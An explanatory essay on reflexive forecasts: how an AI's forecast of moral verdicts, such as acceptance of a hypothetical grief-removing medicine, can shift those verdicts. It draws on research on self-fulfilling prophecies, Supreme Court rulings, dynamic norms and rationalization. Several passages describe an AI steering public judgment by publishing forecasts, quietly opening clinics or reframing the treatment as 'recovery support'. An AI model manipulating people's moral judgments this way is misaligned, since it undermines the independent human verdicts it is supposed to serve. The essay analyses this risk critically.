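# How an AI's forecasts of moral judgments change those judgments

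## How can a forecast of a moral judgment change the judgment?

Some forecasts, called *reflexive forecasts*, affect the outcomes they predict. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail can lead customers to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals may then cause the failure. Social scientists have studied this effect in banking, elections, medicine and schooling. The outcome can also be a moral judgment. AI makes that case more pressing because an AI may create a new option and also predict how people will judge it.

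Suppose an AI has designed a course of medicine that removes a bereaved person's grief but leaves their memories. Before anyone has used it, the AI forecasts that five years from now 70 percent of people will accept it, meaning they will judge it permissible.

A *verdict* is the moral judgment that a person or a society reaches on an option, such as "permissible" or "wrong". The *baseline verdict* is the one they would reach if no one had made or used a forecast. Suppose that 40 percent of people would accept the grief treatment at baseline, an AI's forecast of 70 percent reaches the public, and five years later 70 percent accept it. The forecast was accurate partly because it raised acceptance, but comparing it with the final poll would not reveal that influence.

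### Why an AI would forecast verdicts

People's present values do not settle every case that a new technology can raise. Most people think it is good to relieve pain, but many also think that the living owe some grief to the dead, or that grief is part of having loved someone. Nobody had to rank these beliefs before a treatment let people stop grieving at will. A survey taken when the treatment was invented would record reactions to a description, from people who had never met a widow who took it or had to decide whether to give it to a child. An AI instructed to offer only what people approve of therefore has a reason to predict how they will judge the treatment once they have experience with it, instead of relying on that survey.

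Some proposals in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act on human intentions and values) build the AI's goal around such a forecast. The best known is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). It proposes that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish to be, but only to the extent that those extrapolated wishes agree.

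An AI on this plan has to predict a judgment that nobody has made, under conditions that may never arrive, so nobody can check the prediction. The forecast for the grief treatment can be checked after five years, but the judgment it predicts is also easier to influence, because anything the AI does with the forecast happens while people are still making up their minds. A hypothetical judgment is safer from such influence, but only the first time. Once the AI has acted on its extrapolation, its actions have changed the people whose wishes it extrapolates next.

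### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, by the sociologist Robert Merton (1948), gave the phenomenon its usual name and its best-known illustration. In Merton's parable, set in 1932, a rumor spreads that a solvent bank is insolvent, and some depositors queue to withdraw their money. The queue alarms other depositors, who join it, and their withdrawals make the bank insolvent. Merton contrasts this with astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet does not influence its orbit.

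Michael Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, separates the steps of a bank run. One depositor believes the bank is insolvent and withdraws money, which gives a second depositor grounds for the same belief. The second withdrawal does the same for a third depositor, and so on until the bank fails. A forecast that helps in this way to bring about what it predicts is a *self-fulfilling forecast*. Merton thought the worst part came afterwards, when the prophet can point to the actual course of events as proof of having been right all along. He called the result a "reign of error".

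A forecast can also be *self-defeating*, meaning that it helps to prevent what it predicts. Merton mentioned this type in a footnote, as the "suicidal prophecy", but did not pursue it. In the Book of Jonah, God sends Jonah to announce the destruction of Nineveh. Jonah first runs away because he fears that the people will repent and God will forgive them. When he finally delivers the prophecy, they do repent, and the city survives. Yotam Harel's *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (2026) takes an economic example from the philosopher Roger Buck. An economist predicts an oversupply of wheat and a sharp fall in price, the growers believe the forecast and use their land for other things, and the oversupply never comes. A forecast of 90 percent acceptance for the grief treatment could likewise defeat itself if it frightened the treatment's opponents into a campaign.

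In *Unended Quest*, the philosopher Karl Popper explains that he used the name "Oedipus effect" for the influence of a prediction on the predicted event, whether the prediction makes the event more or less likely. He chose the name because the oracle played so large a part in fulfilling its own prophecy. (Laius, warned that his son would kill him, abandoned the infant, so Oedipus grew up unable to recognize the father he later killed.) Popper believed for a time that this effect set the social sciences apart from the natural ones, but gave up the idea because expectations often help to produce what is expected in biology too. Harel also rejects a boundary between the sciences, but holds that the effect occurs only where agents are involved, as they are in any moral verdict.

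Harel describes a disagreement about when a forecast counts as reflexive. The philosopher George Romanos (1973) required that the way a forecaster words and spreads a prediction be a cause of its coming out true or false. Kopec (2011) required only that spreading it change the probability of the predicted event. The grief example shows the difference. Suppose that announcing "70 percent" raises acceptance from 40 percent to 55. The forecast has changed many people's judgments, but it is still wrong by 15 points. If the AI had instead announced "most people will accept the treatment" and shifted opinion by the same amount, the forecast would have been self-fulfilling, false at 40 percent but true at 55. Kopec's looser test suits moral opinion better, because a precise forecast can shift opinion a lot and still be wrong. Whether some number would stay true after people read it is a separate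 problem, about what mathematicians call fixed points.

### From forecast to outcome

Owen King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, break self-fulfilling prophecy into four elements. Their running example is an experiment that Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson reported in 1968. The researchers gave every child in an elementary school an intelligence test disguised as a test that could predict intellectual "blooming". They picked about 20 percent of the children at random and told the teachers that these children would make remarkable gains. Eight months later the chosen children had gained significantly more on the same test than the others.

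The size of such effects is in dispute. King and Mertens cite a review that warns against overstating it. Biggs suspects that teachers in later replications distrusted any psychologist who brought them a list of talented pupils, which would have weakened the effect. He finds more convincing support in data from Michigan schools, where teachers' expectations affected later performance even after researchers controlled for earlier performance and many other variables.

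A forecast can begin to change a moral judgment only if someone treats it as credible, that is, as information fit to rely on. King and Mertens list reasons for doing so that have little to do with evidence: the forecaster has a reputation, the forecast is agreeable, other people are relying on it, no other forecast is available, or a procedure requires one. Several of these would apply to the grief treatment. The AI invented the treatment and may look like the authority on it, bereaved people may hope that others will approve of it, and there may be no other five-year forecast.

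Next, someone or something has to use the forecast. A teacher can act on a prediction by choosing harder exercises. A forecaster can pass it on to others. A computer can use it in another calculation without human involvement. Even coming to expect the outcome is a use in King and Mertens's sense, because the person can draw on that expectation later.

The use of the forecast must then affect the system in which the outcome occurs. Using a forecast of Halley's comet doesn't affect the comet's path.

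Finally, the predicted outcome has to occur because of how people or machines used the forecast. King and Mertens distinguish two ways this can happen. In a *transformative* case, the outcome would not have happened without the forecast, as when acceptance would have been 40 percent but the forecast raises it to 70. In an *operative* case, the forecast produces the outcome, but something else would have produced it anyway. They compare this to a careless bonfire that starts a forest fire shortly before lightning would have. A *self-securing* prophecy narrowly fails the condition, because the forecast would have guaranteed the outcome but didn't need to. For example, a teacher who expects an excellent essay is prepared to mark it generously, but the essay earns the high mark on its merits.

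The operative case deserves more attention for verdicts than for forest fires. Suppose 70 percent of people would have come to accept the grief treatment after years of knowing people who had taken it. But then the AI publishes its forecast, and the same 70 percent accept the treatment early because they have heard that most people will. Their reasons are now different, so anyone who values a moral judgment for the thought that went into it has lost something, even though the percentage is the same.

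Biggs counts a prophecy as self-fulfilling only if at least some of those involved misunderstand what is causing what, a condition that King and Mertens leave out of their definition. British drivers keep to the left because they expect other drivers to, but they know this, so Biggs does not count the convention as a self-fulfilling prophecy. A reader makes the mistake he describes by taking "70 percent" as a neutral report of where moral opinion is going when the report is helping to move it. King and Mertens make a similar point: if everyone involved knows that a prediction will come true only because they act on it, it is a step towards bringing about the outcome and no longer a genuine prediction.

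### When the thing changes and when its assessment changes

King and Mertens distinguish two ways a system can be sensitive to a forecast, and illustrate both with a teacher who expects a student to succeed. The teacher may set harder exercises, so the student learns more and earns a high mark. King and Mertens call this *substantive* sensitivity, because using the forecast has changed the thing it is about. Alternatively, the teacher may do nothing differently until the examinations, then mark the student's work generously because of the same expectation. The student has learned as much as they would have without the forecast, and the high mark comes from *interpretive* sensitivity, a change in how someone measures or assesses the thing.

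Predictive policing gives a less obvious example. A computer system marks a district as a future crime hotspot, and the police send extra patrols. The patrols record more offenses, so the district's crime rate goes up, even though residents may be behaving just as before.

How much interpretive sensitivity can affect a judgment depends on how much room the forecast's wording leaves for interpretation. A teacher can decide what counts as success if the forecast is "This student will succeed," but has almost no room to interpret "This student will answer at least forty of the fifty multiple-choice questions correctly," provided that nobody disputes the answer key.

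Biggs would not count the charitable marking, because he requires that the person or thing actually become as predicted. When the believer merely perceives it that way, Biggs calls this confirmation bias.

### Why verdicts are an exposed target

Both kinds of sensitivity can affect the verdict about the grief treatment. A forecast of wide acceptance might change the situation people are judging. For instance, employers might shorten bereavement leave because they expect most mourners to take the medicine, which would make refusing it harder. Or the forecast might change no facts about the treatment and only lead people to view it more favorably.

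When a forecast of a pupil's mark changes only how the marker grades the essay, the change is a measurement error. The essay is no better, and a marker who hadn't heard the forecast could show this. A forecast of moral judgments is different because the outcome it predicts is itself an assessment. If people who read the forecast judge the treatment more leniently as a result, acceptance has really risen, and an accurate opinion poll would show the rise. Biggs's disagreement with King and Mertens therefore does not arise here, since a bias in people's assessment of the treatment is a real change in what was forecast.

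King and Mertens use a story about police captains to show why a separate measurement matters. A software fault makes a city's hotspot predictions essentially random, and nobody notices. One captain sends extra officers to the predicted hotspots. They record more crime there, and she ends the month pleased with the system. A second captain rotates her officers through the hotspots but keeps the level of patrol the same. She finds no more crime there than elsewhere and starts to ask questions. A third sends officers away from the hotspots to spare them stress, so few are present to record any crime, and the failure of the predictions alerts her too. Only the first captain, whose use of the predictions made them come true, gets no warning, a situation King and Mertens call "errors without error signals".

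Someone could still expose that captain by measuring crime in a way that does not depend on patrols, such as asking residents what crimes they have experienced. But if the AI's "70 percent" was just as random and came true because people trusted it, an investigator who distrusted the first poll could run a second one and get the same result.

A comparison group would help somewhat. King and Mertens point out that a controlled study, in which some group does not get the forecast, can reveal reflexivity, but that practical decisions often have to be made before one can be run. If 40 percent of people whom the forecast had not reached accepted the treatment, and 70 percent of everyone else did, the forecast would be the likely cause. The comparison would show that opinion had moved, but not that the new opinion was worse. Someone who thinks the treatment is right or wrong whatever anyone believes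 can say that the 70 percent may be mistaken, though no poll will show it. Someone who thinks moral truth consists in what people judge has more trouble saying what the error was, beyond a departure from the baseline.

Defining the baseline is also difficult. Merton defined the self-fulfilling prophecy as false at the start, but Biggs objects that in some cases there is no prior state of affairs for the belief to be false about. When police attack an unruly crowd and the crowd fights back, he doubts that it makes sense to ask whether the crowd was peaceable by nature, and asks instead what would have happened if the police had shown restraint. The baseline for a moral judgment can be defined in the same way. Most people had no view of the grief treatment before it existed, so their baseline verdict is the one they would have reached without the forecast. This assumes that having no forecast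 is a neutral condition, which is open to argument.

When users see no errors, they trust the forecaster more. King and Mertens describe a *credibility feedback loop*, in which users take forecasts that their own actions made true as evidence of the forecaster's skill and rely more on later forecasts. In an *outcome feedback loop*, the altered results also become data for new forecasts. An AI that learned from the 70 percent acceptance of the grief treatment might generalize to other painful emotions and forecast high acceptance for a treatment that removes guilt.

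A low forecast can also keep its own errors from being discovered. King and Mertens give the example of a coma patient for whom doctors predict a poor outcome. Because of this prognosis, the doctors withdraw life support and the patient dies, so no one can learn whether the prognosis was wrong. Similarly, if an AI forecast 10 percent acceptance for the grief treatment and shelved it, people would never get the experience of it that might have led them to judge it more favorably.

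In that last case the AI need not have told anyone its forecast. Definitions such as Romanos's and Kopec's do not fit the case well, because they depend on how a forecaster spreads a prediction. King and Mertens's definition does fit, because it requires only that the forecast be in use. Under this broader definition, a forecast can affect a judgment in three ways. First, the AI can publish the forecast. If it announces that 70 percent will accept the grief treatment, people who were undecided take the figure as a sign of what reasonable people think. Second, the AI can act on the forecast without publishing it, for example by opening clinics and training nurses, so that the treatment is already an ordinary part of hospital care when the public first judges it. Third, the forecast can affect how the AI frames the treatment. Because the AI expects acceptance, it introduces the treatment to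 families as "recovery support" rather than "the removal of grief", and they judge what those words bring to mind.

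## What happens when the forecast is published?

Readers of a forecast that 70 percent of people will accept the grief treatment learn only what an AI expects other people to think. They get no new information about the medicine, and no reasons to weigh, as they would from a chatbot that argued for the treatment. The forecast can still change their own judgment in several ways, not all in the same direction.

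### Why people might move towards a forecast or away from it

Some people want to agree with the majority, or at least not to stand out from it. A published forecast shows them which side the majority is expected to take, so they can join it early. If they conform, publication increases support for whichever side the forecast puts ahead, so a forecast of 70 percent acceptance raises acceptance and a forecast of 30 percent lowers it.

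Other readers may treat the forecast as evidence about the treatment. If seven in ten people will approve after living alongside it for five years, perhaps they will have learned something in its favor. The forecast's effect then depends on how it differs from what the reader expected. Someone who assumed that nearly everyone would welcome the treatment may become more doubtful after reading that only 70 percent will. The forecast should influence readers less if they realize that it will itself sway many of the people who approve, because their approval is then weaker evidence.

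A forecast can also make the treatment seem inevitable. People often come to terms with things they cannot prevent, and someone who expects every hospital to offer the medicine may stop looking for objections to it. This effect depends on how certain the treatment's arrival seems, and hardly at all on how many people will like it. A forecast that every hospital will offer the treatment might therefore reduce opposition more than a forecast that 70 percent of people will accept it.

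The German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann argued that people who expect to end up in a minority keep quiet because they fear isolation. Their silence makes the minority look smaller than it is, which leads more people to keep quiet. She called this process the spiral of silence. Fear of isolation should change what people say before it changes what they think, so an opponent of the grief treatment might tell an interviewer that it is acceptable and still mark it "wrong" on an anonymous form.

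Two other reactions work against the forecast. One is what the psychologist Jack Brehm called *reactance*, people's resistance when they feel that something threatens their freedom to choose. A person who reads that they will come to accept the treatment may hold out against it to show that the decision is theirs. Reactance pushes people away from the forecast whichever outcome it predicts. A forecast of 90 percent acceptance may also lead opponents to campaign and supporters to relax, which could make the forecast too high. The opponents' own views stay the same, but acceptance falls because undecided people hear more from them.

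In election research, a *bandwagon effect* is a net gain for the candidate whom a poll shows ahead, and an *underdog effect* is a net gain for the one behind. Both terms appear in the title of the economist Herbert Simon's 1954 proof about election forecasts. Neither identifies a cause, since a bandwagon effect could come from conformity, inference or resignation. Shifts in the two directions can also cancel, so a poll might influence many voters without changing the totals. Elections are an imperfect guide to moral judgment because voters have tactical reasons to respond to polls. They may desert a candidate who cannot win, or stay at home when the race looks settled. People have no such tactical reasons when they judge whether a grief treatment is permissible.

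### Forecasts of a court ruling

In June 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Obergefell v. Hodges* that same-sex couples have a right to marry. In *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, Tankard and Paluck (2017) studied how the ruling, and the expectation of it, affected public opinion. They measured *perceived norms* (what people believe others think and accept) separately from *personal attitudes* (what people themselves think). Someone who opposes same-sex marriage can come to believe that most Americans support it without changing their own view.

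Before the Supreme Court ruled on same-sex marriage, Tankard and Paluck ran an experiment with 1,673 people, according to Princeton University's *Supreme Court Rulings Can Signal a Shift in Societal Norms* (2017). One group read a fake expert opinion saying a ruling in favor was very likely, and the other read one saying it was very unlikely. People who read the favorable forecast gave higher estimates of public support for same-sex marriage. Their own attitudes were more accepting too, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Supreme Court Ruling on Gay Marriage Changed Perception of Norms*.

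This is good evidence that a forecast can affect a moral attitude, because readers were randomly assigned to a version. But with only two groups, we can't tell whether the favorable forecast raised support, the unfavorable one lowered it, or both. The experts were also predicting what nine judges would do, which is only indirectly a forecast of future public opinion.

Tankard and Paluck then surveyed 1,063 people five times between March and late July of 2015. Right after the real ruling, participants believed more strongly that Americans supported same-sex marriage and that support would keep growing. The change was still present weeks later among both liberals and conservatives. Participants' own attitudes did not reliably change.

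It is not clear why attitudes moved in the experiment but not in the survey. One possibility is that many people already expected the ruling by March, so any effect of that expectation came before the survey began. Another is that the experiment compared people who had read opposite forecasts, which would make a small influence easier to detect. Tankard attributes the stability of opinions to the other beliefs, such as religious ones, that support them. If she is right, a forecast about the grief treatment might have more influence than one about same-sex marriage, because most people would not yet have an opinion of the treatment for their other beliefs to support.

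A later case went the other way. On May 2, 2022, Politico published a leaked draft of the Court's opinion in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, which ended the constitutional right to abortion. Americans then had something close to a reliable forecast of the ruling for more than seven weeks before it was official. In *Effects of a US Supreme Court ruling to restrict abortion rights*, Clark, Paluck and colleagues surveyed people before the leak, after it, and again after the ruling, using both repeat respondents and fresh samples.

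After the ruling, people's estimates of how many Americans support legal abortion rose by 2.4 percentage points among the repeat respondents and 2.0 points in the fresh samples. The perceived norm had moved in the opposite direction from the Court. For comparison, Clark and colleagues note that actual opinion had moved about 6 points in a decade. They think heavy coverage of opposition to the ruling caused the shift in estimates. On Twitter, for instance, polls showing that most Americans supported legal access drew a lot of engagement. These polls were accurate, and people who saw them learned of the majority's view because the Court had ruled against it.

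Clark and colleagues first asked about this perceived norm after the leak, so their figures show only what the official ruling added. An earlier *Behavioral Scientist* magazine article from the same laboratory, *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans' Views Toward Abortion Change?*, reports a similar rise after the leak, but the journal article's data can't be used to check that.

Personal attitudes moved less, and not all in one direction. Moral opposition to abortion did not change detectably among the repeat respondents or in the fresh samples. Support for legal access rose 2.6 points in the fresh samples but did not change detectably among the repeat respondents. After the leak, the share of Republicans who thought the Court should overturn *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that established a right to abortion, rose 5.7 points among repeat respondents and 12.2 points in the fresh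 samples. People already sympathetic to the announced outcome seem to have moved towards it.

The case concerned a limit of 15 weeks of pregnancy. After the ruling, respondents as a whole lowered their average estimate of when a fetus can survive outside the womb from above 15 weeks to below it. A figure in the news can apparently change a belief relevant to a moral question without changing people's moral opposition.

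News of a liberal ruling can also provoke resistance. In *Homonegative attitudes after Obergefell v. Hodges*, Turnbull-Dugarte (2020) studied Israelis interviewed for the European Social Survey around the time of the US ruling on same-sex marriage. Whether they answered before or after the news was more or less random. He reports a backlash against homosexuality among those who answered afterwards. He calls it "anticipatory", presumably because the ruling had no legal force in Israel. This working paper covers a single event, so it shows that such a backlash can happen but not how common it is.

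### News that opinion is changing

A forecast of 70 percent acceptance also describes a trend if people know that acceptance is now 40 percent. Sparkman and Walton (2017), in *Dynamic Norms Promote Sustainable Behavior, Even if It Is Counternormative*, studied how people respond to trends. They call information about what people do now a *static norm* and information about how behavior is changing a *dynamic norm*. Most of their experiments were about eating less meat, which only a minority of Americans try to do.

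In one comparison, according to the marketing service WARC, some participants read that 30 percent of Americans try to limit how much meat they eat, while others read that 30 percent had started trying to in the last five years. The second group was less interested in eating meat. Sparkman and Walton then tried two such wordings on people queuing for lunch at a Stanford campus café. Stanford News (2017) reports that 34 percent of those who read that some people "are starting to limit" how much meat they eat ordered a meatless lunch, compared with 17 percent of those who read that some people "limit" it. Among people who read neither statement, 21 percent ordered a meatless lunch, so telling people about a minority's present habits did not encourage them to do the same.

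Sparkman and Walton found two beliefs that helped explain the effect. Participants who read about the trend expected people to eat less meat in future and conformed to that norm in advance, which the researchers call *preconformity*. They also inferred that eating less meat mattered to the people who were changing. This resembles the inference that a majority must have good reasons, although here a growing minority was enough to prompt it.

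Simple conformity would not explain this result, since 30 percent is a minority in both sentences. An AI's forecast that acceptance of the grief treatment will rise might likewise increase acceptance, even if the forecast falls short of a majority. For example, people who would be put off by reading that 30 percent accept the treatment could be attracted by reading that acceptance will rise from 10 percent to 30 percent.

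The café result may overstate what happens outside such experiments. *Developing a Scalable Dynamic Norm Menu-Based Intervention to Reduce Meat Consumption* (Sparkman, Weitz and colleagues, 2020) tested similar messages on restaurant and web menus in four field experiments. In the first three, vegetarian orders rose by 1 to 2.5 percentage points, and the increase was not always statistically significant. In the fourth, the message significantly reduced vegetarian orders, by 3.7 points according to *Burdens of proof for dynamic norms interventions*, in the newsletter Regression to the Meat. Since this kind of message can raise or lower vegetarian orders, the doubling in one café should not be used as an estimate for the public. People can also choose their lunch without deciding whether eating meat is wrong.

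### When people know that an AI has predicted them

In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) tested whether a machine's prediction affects people even when they don't know what was predicted. Their four studies, with 1,305 participants in total, were based on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick made famous in 1969.

The participant sees two boxes, A and B, and may take both or only Box B. Box A always holds $1. An AI has supposedly already predicted the choice. Box B holds $3 if the AI predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it predicted that the participant would take both. The contents are fixed before the participant chooses, and the participant does not know what Box B holds.

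The argument for taking both boxes is that it pays $1 more than taking Box B alone, whatever is in Box B. The argument for taking only Box B is that if the AI is good at predicting people, those who do so will usually get $3, while those who take both will usually get $1. Decision theorists call the first kind of reasoning causal, because it is based on what the choice can cause, and the second evidential, because it treats the choice as evidence of what the AI has already predicted.

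In the first study, 41 of 100 people took only Box B when they believed an AI had made the prediction, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel decided the contents. In the second study, which had 601 participants, about 45 percent took only Box B with an AI and about 15 percent with a random generator. Having an eight-message conversation with a chatbot that claimed to be profiling the participant did not significantly change the result for the AI (42 percent).

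Naito and Shirado combined the two studies into an odds ratio of 3.39, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.45 to 4.70. The odds here are the number of people who took only Box B divided by the number who didn't, so the ratio does not mean that 3.39 times as many people took only Box B. In the first study the odds were 41 to 59 with the AI and 26 to 74 with the wheel, a ratio of about 2. The combined figure is higher because the second study was larger and had a ratio above 4.

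No AI made predictions in these games. In the first study, the program always "predicted" Box B alone. Participants had no information about its accuracy, but in the second study they guessed on average that it would match their choice about 62 or 63 times in 100.

Participants' confidence in the AI does not fully explain their choices. If *p* is the chance that the AI is right, an evidential reasoner expects 3*p* dollars from Box B alone and 1 + 3(1 − *p*) dollars from both boxes, so Box B alone is better only when *p* is above two-thirds. The average guess was below that, and people who took one box thought the AI was about as accurate as people who took both did. Naito and Shirado think the choice depends on whether people see it as tied to the one they expected to make, and thus to the prediction. To support this, they fitted a model that mixes causal and evidential reasoning, which matched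 the choices better than purely causal reasoning did but only slightly better than purely evidential reasoning.

Participants' comments suggest that some took only Box B out of contrariness. One assumed the AI would expect a cautious choice and so did the opposite. A count of the boxes people took would group that person with those who deferred to the AI. A poll on the grief treatment could mislead in the same way, since it would record people's answers but not their reasons.

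The third study compared AI with human forecasters in three invented situations. In one, a company has already decided whether to offer a candidate a job, based on a prediction of whether the candidate will go to interviews elsewhere. The participant must say whether to accept another interview. Across the three situations, 10.6 percent of choices followed the one-box pattern when the story mentioned no prediction, compared with 26.7 percent when an AI made the prediction and 36.6 percent when a human expert did. People also behave this way when they think the forecaster is human, and in this study the human's predictions had more influence than the AI's.

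In the fourth study, 201 people played five rounds and learned the AI's prediction after each one. For half of them the AI always predicted "only Box B", and for the other half it always predicted "both". Its accuracy across all participants rose from 50.7 percent in the first round to 59.2 percent in the last, which Naito and Shirado call a self-fulfilling prophecy. The whole increase came from the people predicted to take both boxes, who gradually stopped taking Box B alone.

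At least part of that has a more ordinary explanation. When the AI always predicted "both", Box B was always empty, so anyone who took only that box got nothing. After a few rounds, people could easily learn to take Box A as well. The prediction came true largely because the experimenters had acted on it by leaving Box B empty, and this could happen without people believing in the AI. Their estimates of its accuracy stayed at about 58 percent throughout. There was also no comparison group that played repeated rounds with a random generator. Still, 30.6 percent of the people in this group took only Box B in the last round, about twice the share who had done so with a random generator in the second study, so some of the AI's influence persisted even though Box B had always been empty.

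### Showing people their own scores

Bauer and Gill (2023), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, revealed predictions about behavior that had a moral side. Their 566 participants played the borrower in an investment game. The investor has 10 units of money, each worth ten cents, and can either keep them or hand them all over. If the investor hands them over, the borrower receives 30 units and may return any amount, including nothing.

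A machine-learning model used the borrowers' survey answers to predict whether they would return more than 10 units, enough to leave the investor better off. Before learning which prediction the model had made about them, borrowers decided how much they would return under each possible prediction. This let Bauer and Gill see how the same people responded to correct and incorrect predictions.

Borrowers who received no prediction returned 12.15 units on average. When the borrower and the investor had both seen a favorable score, borrowers returned 13.45. When both had seen an unfavorable score and the investor had invested despite it, borrowers returned 9.13.

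Bauer and Gill suggest two reasons. To separate them, they told another group that the investor had not seen the score. A favorable score raised repayments to 13.22 even when only the borrower knew it, which they attribute to *anchoring*, the tendency to stay near the first figure or cue one meets. An unfavorable score lowered repayments to 10.45 when only the borrower knew it, and to 9.13 when the investor knew it too. Borrowers in the latter case guessed that the investor expected only 5.79 units back, against 12.56 without any prediction. Bauer and Gill think these borrowers used the investor's decision as an excuse, reasoning that someone who invests despite a bad score can't be expecting much. Economists call such an excuse *moral wiggle room*.

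Other borrowers learned that the score came from human experts. The score anchored them about as much as before, but they did not use an unfavorable one as an excuse to return less. When the investor had overridden an unfavorable expert score, borrowers returned 12.03 units, almost as much as with no prediction. They seem to have believed that investors trusted experts more than algorithms, and that ignoring an expert was therefore a real act of trust that deserved repayment.

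The scores influenced borrowers most when they were wrong. Bauer and Gill used a survey question about returning favors to classify each borrower's underlying tendency. Reciprocal borrowers who saw themselves labeled selfish cut their repayments from 13.73 to 9.49 units, while selfish borrowers who saw a favorable score raised theirs from 9.41 to 12.46. Scores that matched a borrower's tendency made no significant difference. Disclosing the scores made the model 19.4 percent more accurate than at baseline because the borrowers it had misclassified moved toward its predictions.

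"Wrong" is a rough label, since the survey question correctly predicted the behavior of borrowers in the no-prediction group only 63.4 percent of the time. Asking people what they would do under each score may also have encouraged them to give different answers. But Bauer and Gill's result fits the idea that how much a forecast moves people depends on how far it is from what they would otherwise have done.

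### When a forecast attracts and when it repels

None of these experiments published an AI's forecast of a moral verdict and then measured the verdict. Tankard and Paluck published forecasts on a moral question, but the supposed forecasters were human and were predicting a court's decision. Naito and Shirado used an AI, but they hid its prediction until people had chosen, and the choice was about money. Bauer and Gill published a machine's predictions, but these concerned how individuals would act, not whether anyone judged an option right or wrong. To find out how a forecast of "70 percent" affects opinion of the grief treatment, researchers would need to show a high forecast to one group, a low one to another and none to a third, then ask all three, anonymously, what they think of the treatment and what they think others think.

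Until someone tests this directly, it is reasonable to expect people's judgments to shift modestly towards the forecast soon after they read it. In the Supreme Court experiment, people were randomly assigned to see different forecasts, and their attitudes differed in the expected direction. The size of the shift and how long it lasts are unknown.

A published forecast probably has the most sway over people who have not made up their minds, which will be most people when the option is new. It probably also has more sway over people who stand to gain from agreeing with it. A widow who wants the medicine but feels guilty about taking it could use the forecast "most people will accept this" much as Bauer and Gill's borrowers used their investors' apparent indifference.

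Wording probably matters as well. Reactance would be likeliest when a forecast tells readers what they themselves will do, as in "you will come to accept this", because a prediction about the public leaves each reader free to disagree. Some participants in Naito and Shirado's third study objected to letting an AI make decisions about them. A forecast about the public could also provoke reactance if its source is unpopular. After the abortion leak, Republicans moved towards the Court's position, while Democrats came to see the Court as less legitimate.

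Once a forecast is public, people see how others react to it. Crowds celebrated the same-sex marriage ruling and protested the abortion ruling, and in each case perceived norms moved toward the crowd's view. An experiment that shows a forecast to people one at a time cannot reproduce this effect. If the grief treatment has few organized opponents, an announcement of 70 percent might meet mostly with acceptance. But if it has many, the announcement could lead them to protest, and undecided people might then conclude that the public opposes the treatment, whatever the AI predicted.

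## What happens when the AI acts on the forecast before people have judged?

An AI that keeps its forecast secret can still influence the verdict by acting on it. An AI that tries to offer only what people approve of might open clinics for the grief treatment if it expects people to accept it, or shelve the treatment if it expects them to reject it. Introducing the treatment may itself raise acceptance, and shelving it leaves no way to find out if the forecast was wrong.

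### Introducing the option

Once clinics are open, people have new reasons to accept the treatment. Some have taken it and would find it painful to conclude they did wrong, and some have friends who work at the clinics. But attitudes can also improve within days of a change taking effect, before anyone has seen how it works out.

In *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018), the psychologist Kristin Laurin used three field studies to test whether people rationalize an expected change more once it arrives. Rationalizing a situation here means viewing it in an exaggeratedly positive light, for example by dwelling on its advantages and playing down its drawbacks. People do this with changes they expect as well as with present conditions.

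According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, Laurin first used Facebook ads to recruit people in San Francisco and asked them about a citywide ban on selling plastic water bottles. Those who answered on the Tuesday just after the ban took effect viewed it more favorably than those who answered on the Tuesday just before. Different people answered on the two days, so some of the gap could come from who happened to respond.

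For the next study, Laurin surveyed smokers in Ontario, where a new law was about to ban smoking in parks and on restaurant patios. The smokers estimated twice how much of their smoking they did in various places. Those who answered the second time after the law took effect lowered their estimates for the prohibited places, while those who answered just before it took effect did not change theirs. Laurin interprets this as smokers playing down how much the law affected them. This is indirect evidence about approval, since a smoker can believe that a law barely affects them and still think it wrong.

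Laurin registered the design and analysis plan of the third study in advance, then surveyed Americans twice before Donald Trump's inauguration and once in the three days after it. Their attitudes to his presidency were more favorable afterwards, seemingly because it felt more real to them. The change also appeared among people who had wanted another candidate and people who thought he had performed badly at the inauguration, so it is very unlikely that the event itself had won them over.

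Laurin concludes that opinion polls about a planned change overestimate how much people will oppose it once it takes effect. An AI could learn this pattern and forecast more acceptance of the grief treatment than any poll shows. The forecast might well be right, but only if someone introduced the treatment.

Her studies cover only the first days after a change. Over longer periods people also learn from experience. *Environmental determinants of infectious and chronic disease prevention behaviours*, a review of qualitative research, describes initial opposition to restrictive health laws and cites studies in which support for smoke-free rules grew, especially over time. Some of that support may be rationalization, and some may come from people who found that they liked the cleaner air. Similarly, a poll would not show whether a widow accepts the grief treatment because she has learned something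 about it from watching a neighbor recover, or because the clinic is not going away.

### When the change is only expected

People's attitudes can begin to shift before an expected change happens. Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, surveyed 288 Democrats, Republicans and nonpartisans shortly before the US presidential election between George W. Bush and Al Gore. They varied how likely each candidate seemed to win and asked how desirable each outcome would be. Democrats and Republicans rated a candidate more desirable when he seemed likelier to win, even if they opposed him (the "sweet lemon" effect). They rated their own candidate less desirable when he seemed less likely to win ("sour grapes"). Across two studies, people adjusted their judgments this way only when they had some personal involvement in the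 outcome.

If an AI announced that grief clinics would open next year, the announcement might start to shift people's judgments of them, and the opening might shift those judgments further. Bereaved people's judgments would probably shift most, because they have the most at stake.

Researchers do not seem to have repeated the election study directly. Laurin's inauguration study supports the general idea, but it measured a change over time and did not manipulate anyone's expectations. There is also evidence of sour grapes in personal life. *Greener grass or sour grapes?* (Pedersen, 2020) summarizes six experiments by Hallgeir Sjåstad, Roy Baumeister and Michael Ent with 1,304 participants, who responded to failure by dismissing the value of future goals.

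The theory behind the effect has held up less well. Kay and colleagues drew partly on cognitive dissonance, the idea that people adjust their attitudes to relieve the discomfort they feel when those attitudes conflict with their other beliefs or actions. In *When replication fails*, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) discuss their failure to reproduce one of the main dissonance experiments. They say the failure does not disprove the theory, and the experiment did not test the election finding. But the failure makes it less certain why people rationalize, and so harder to predict when they will.

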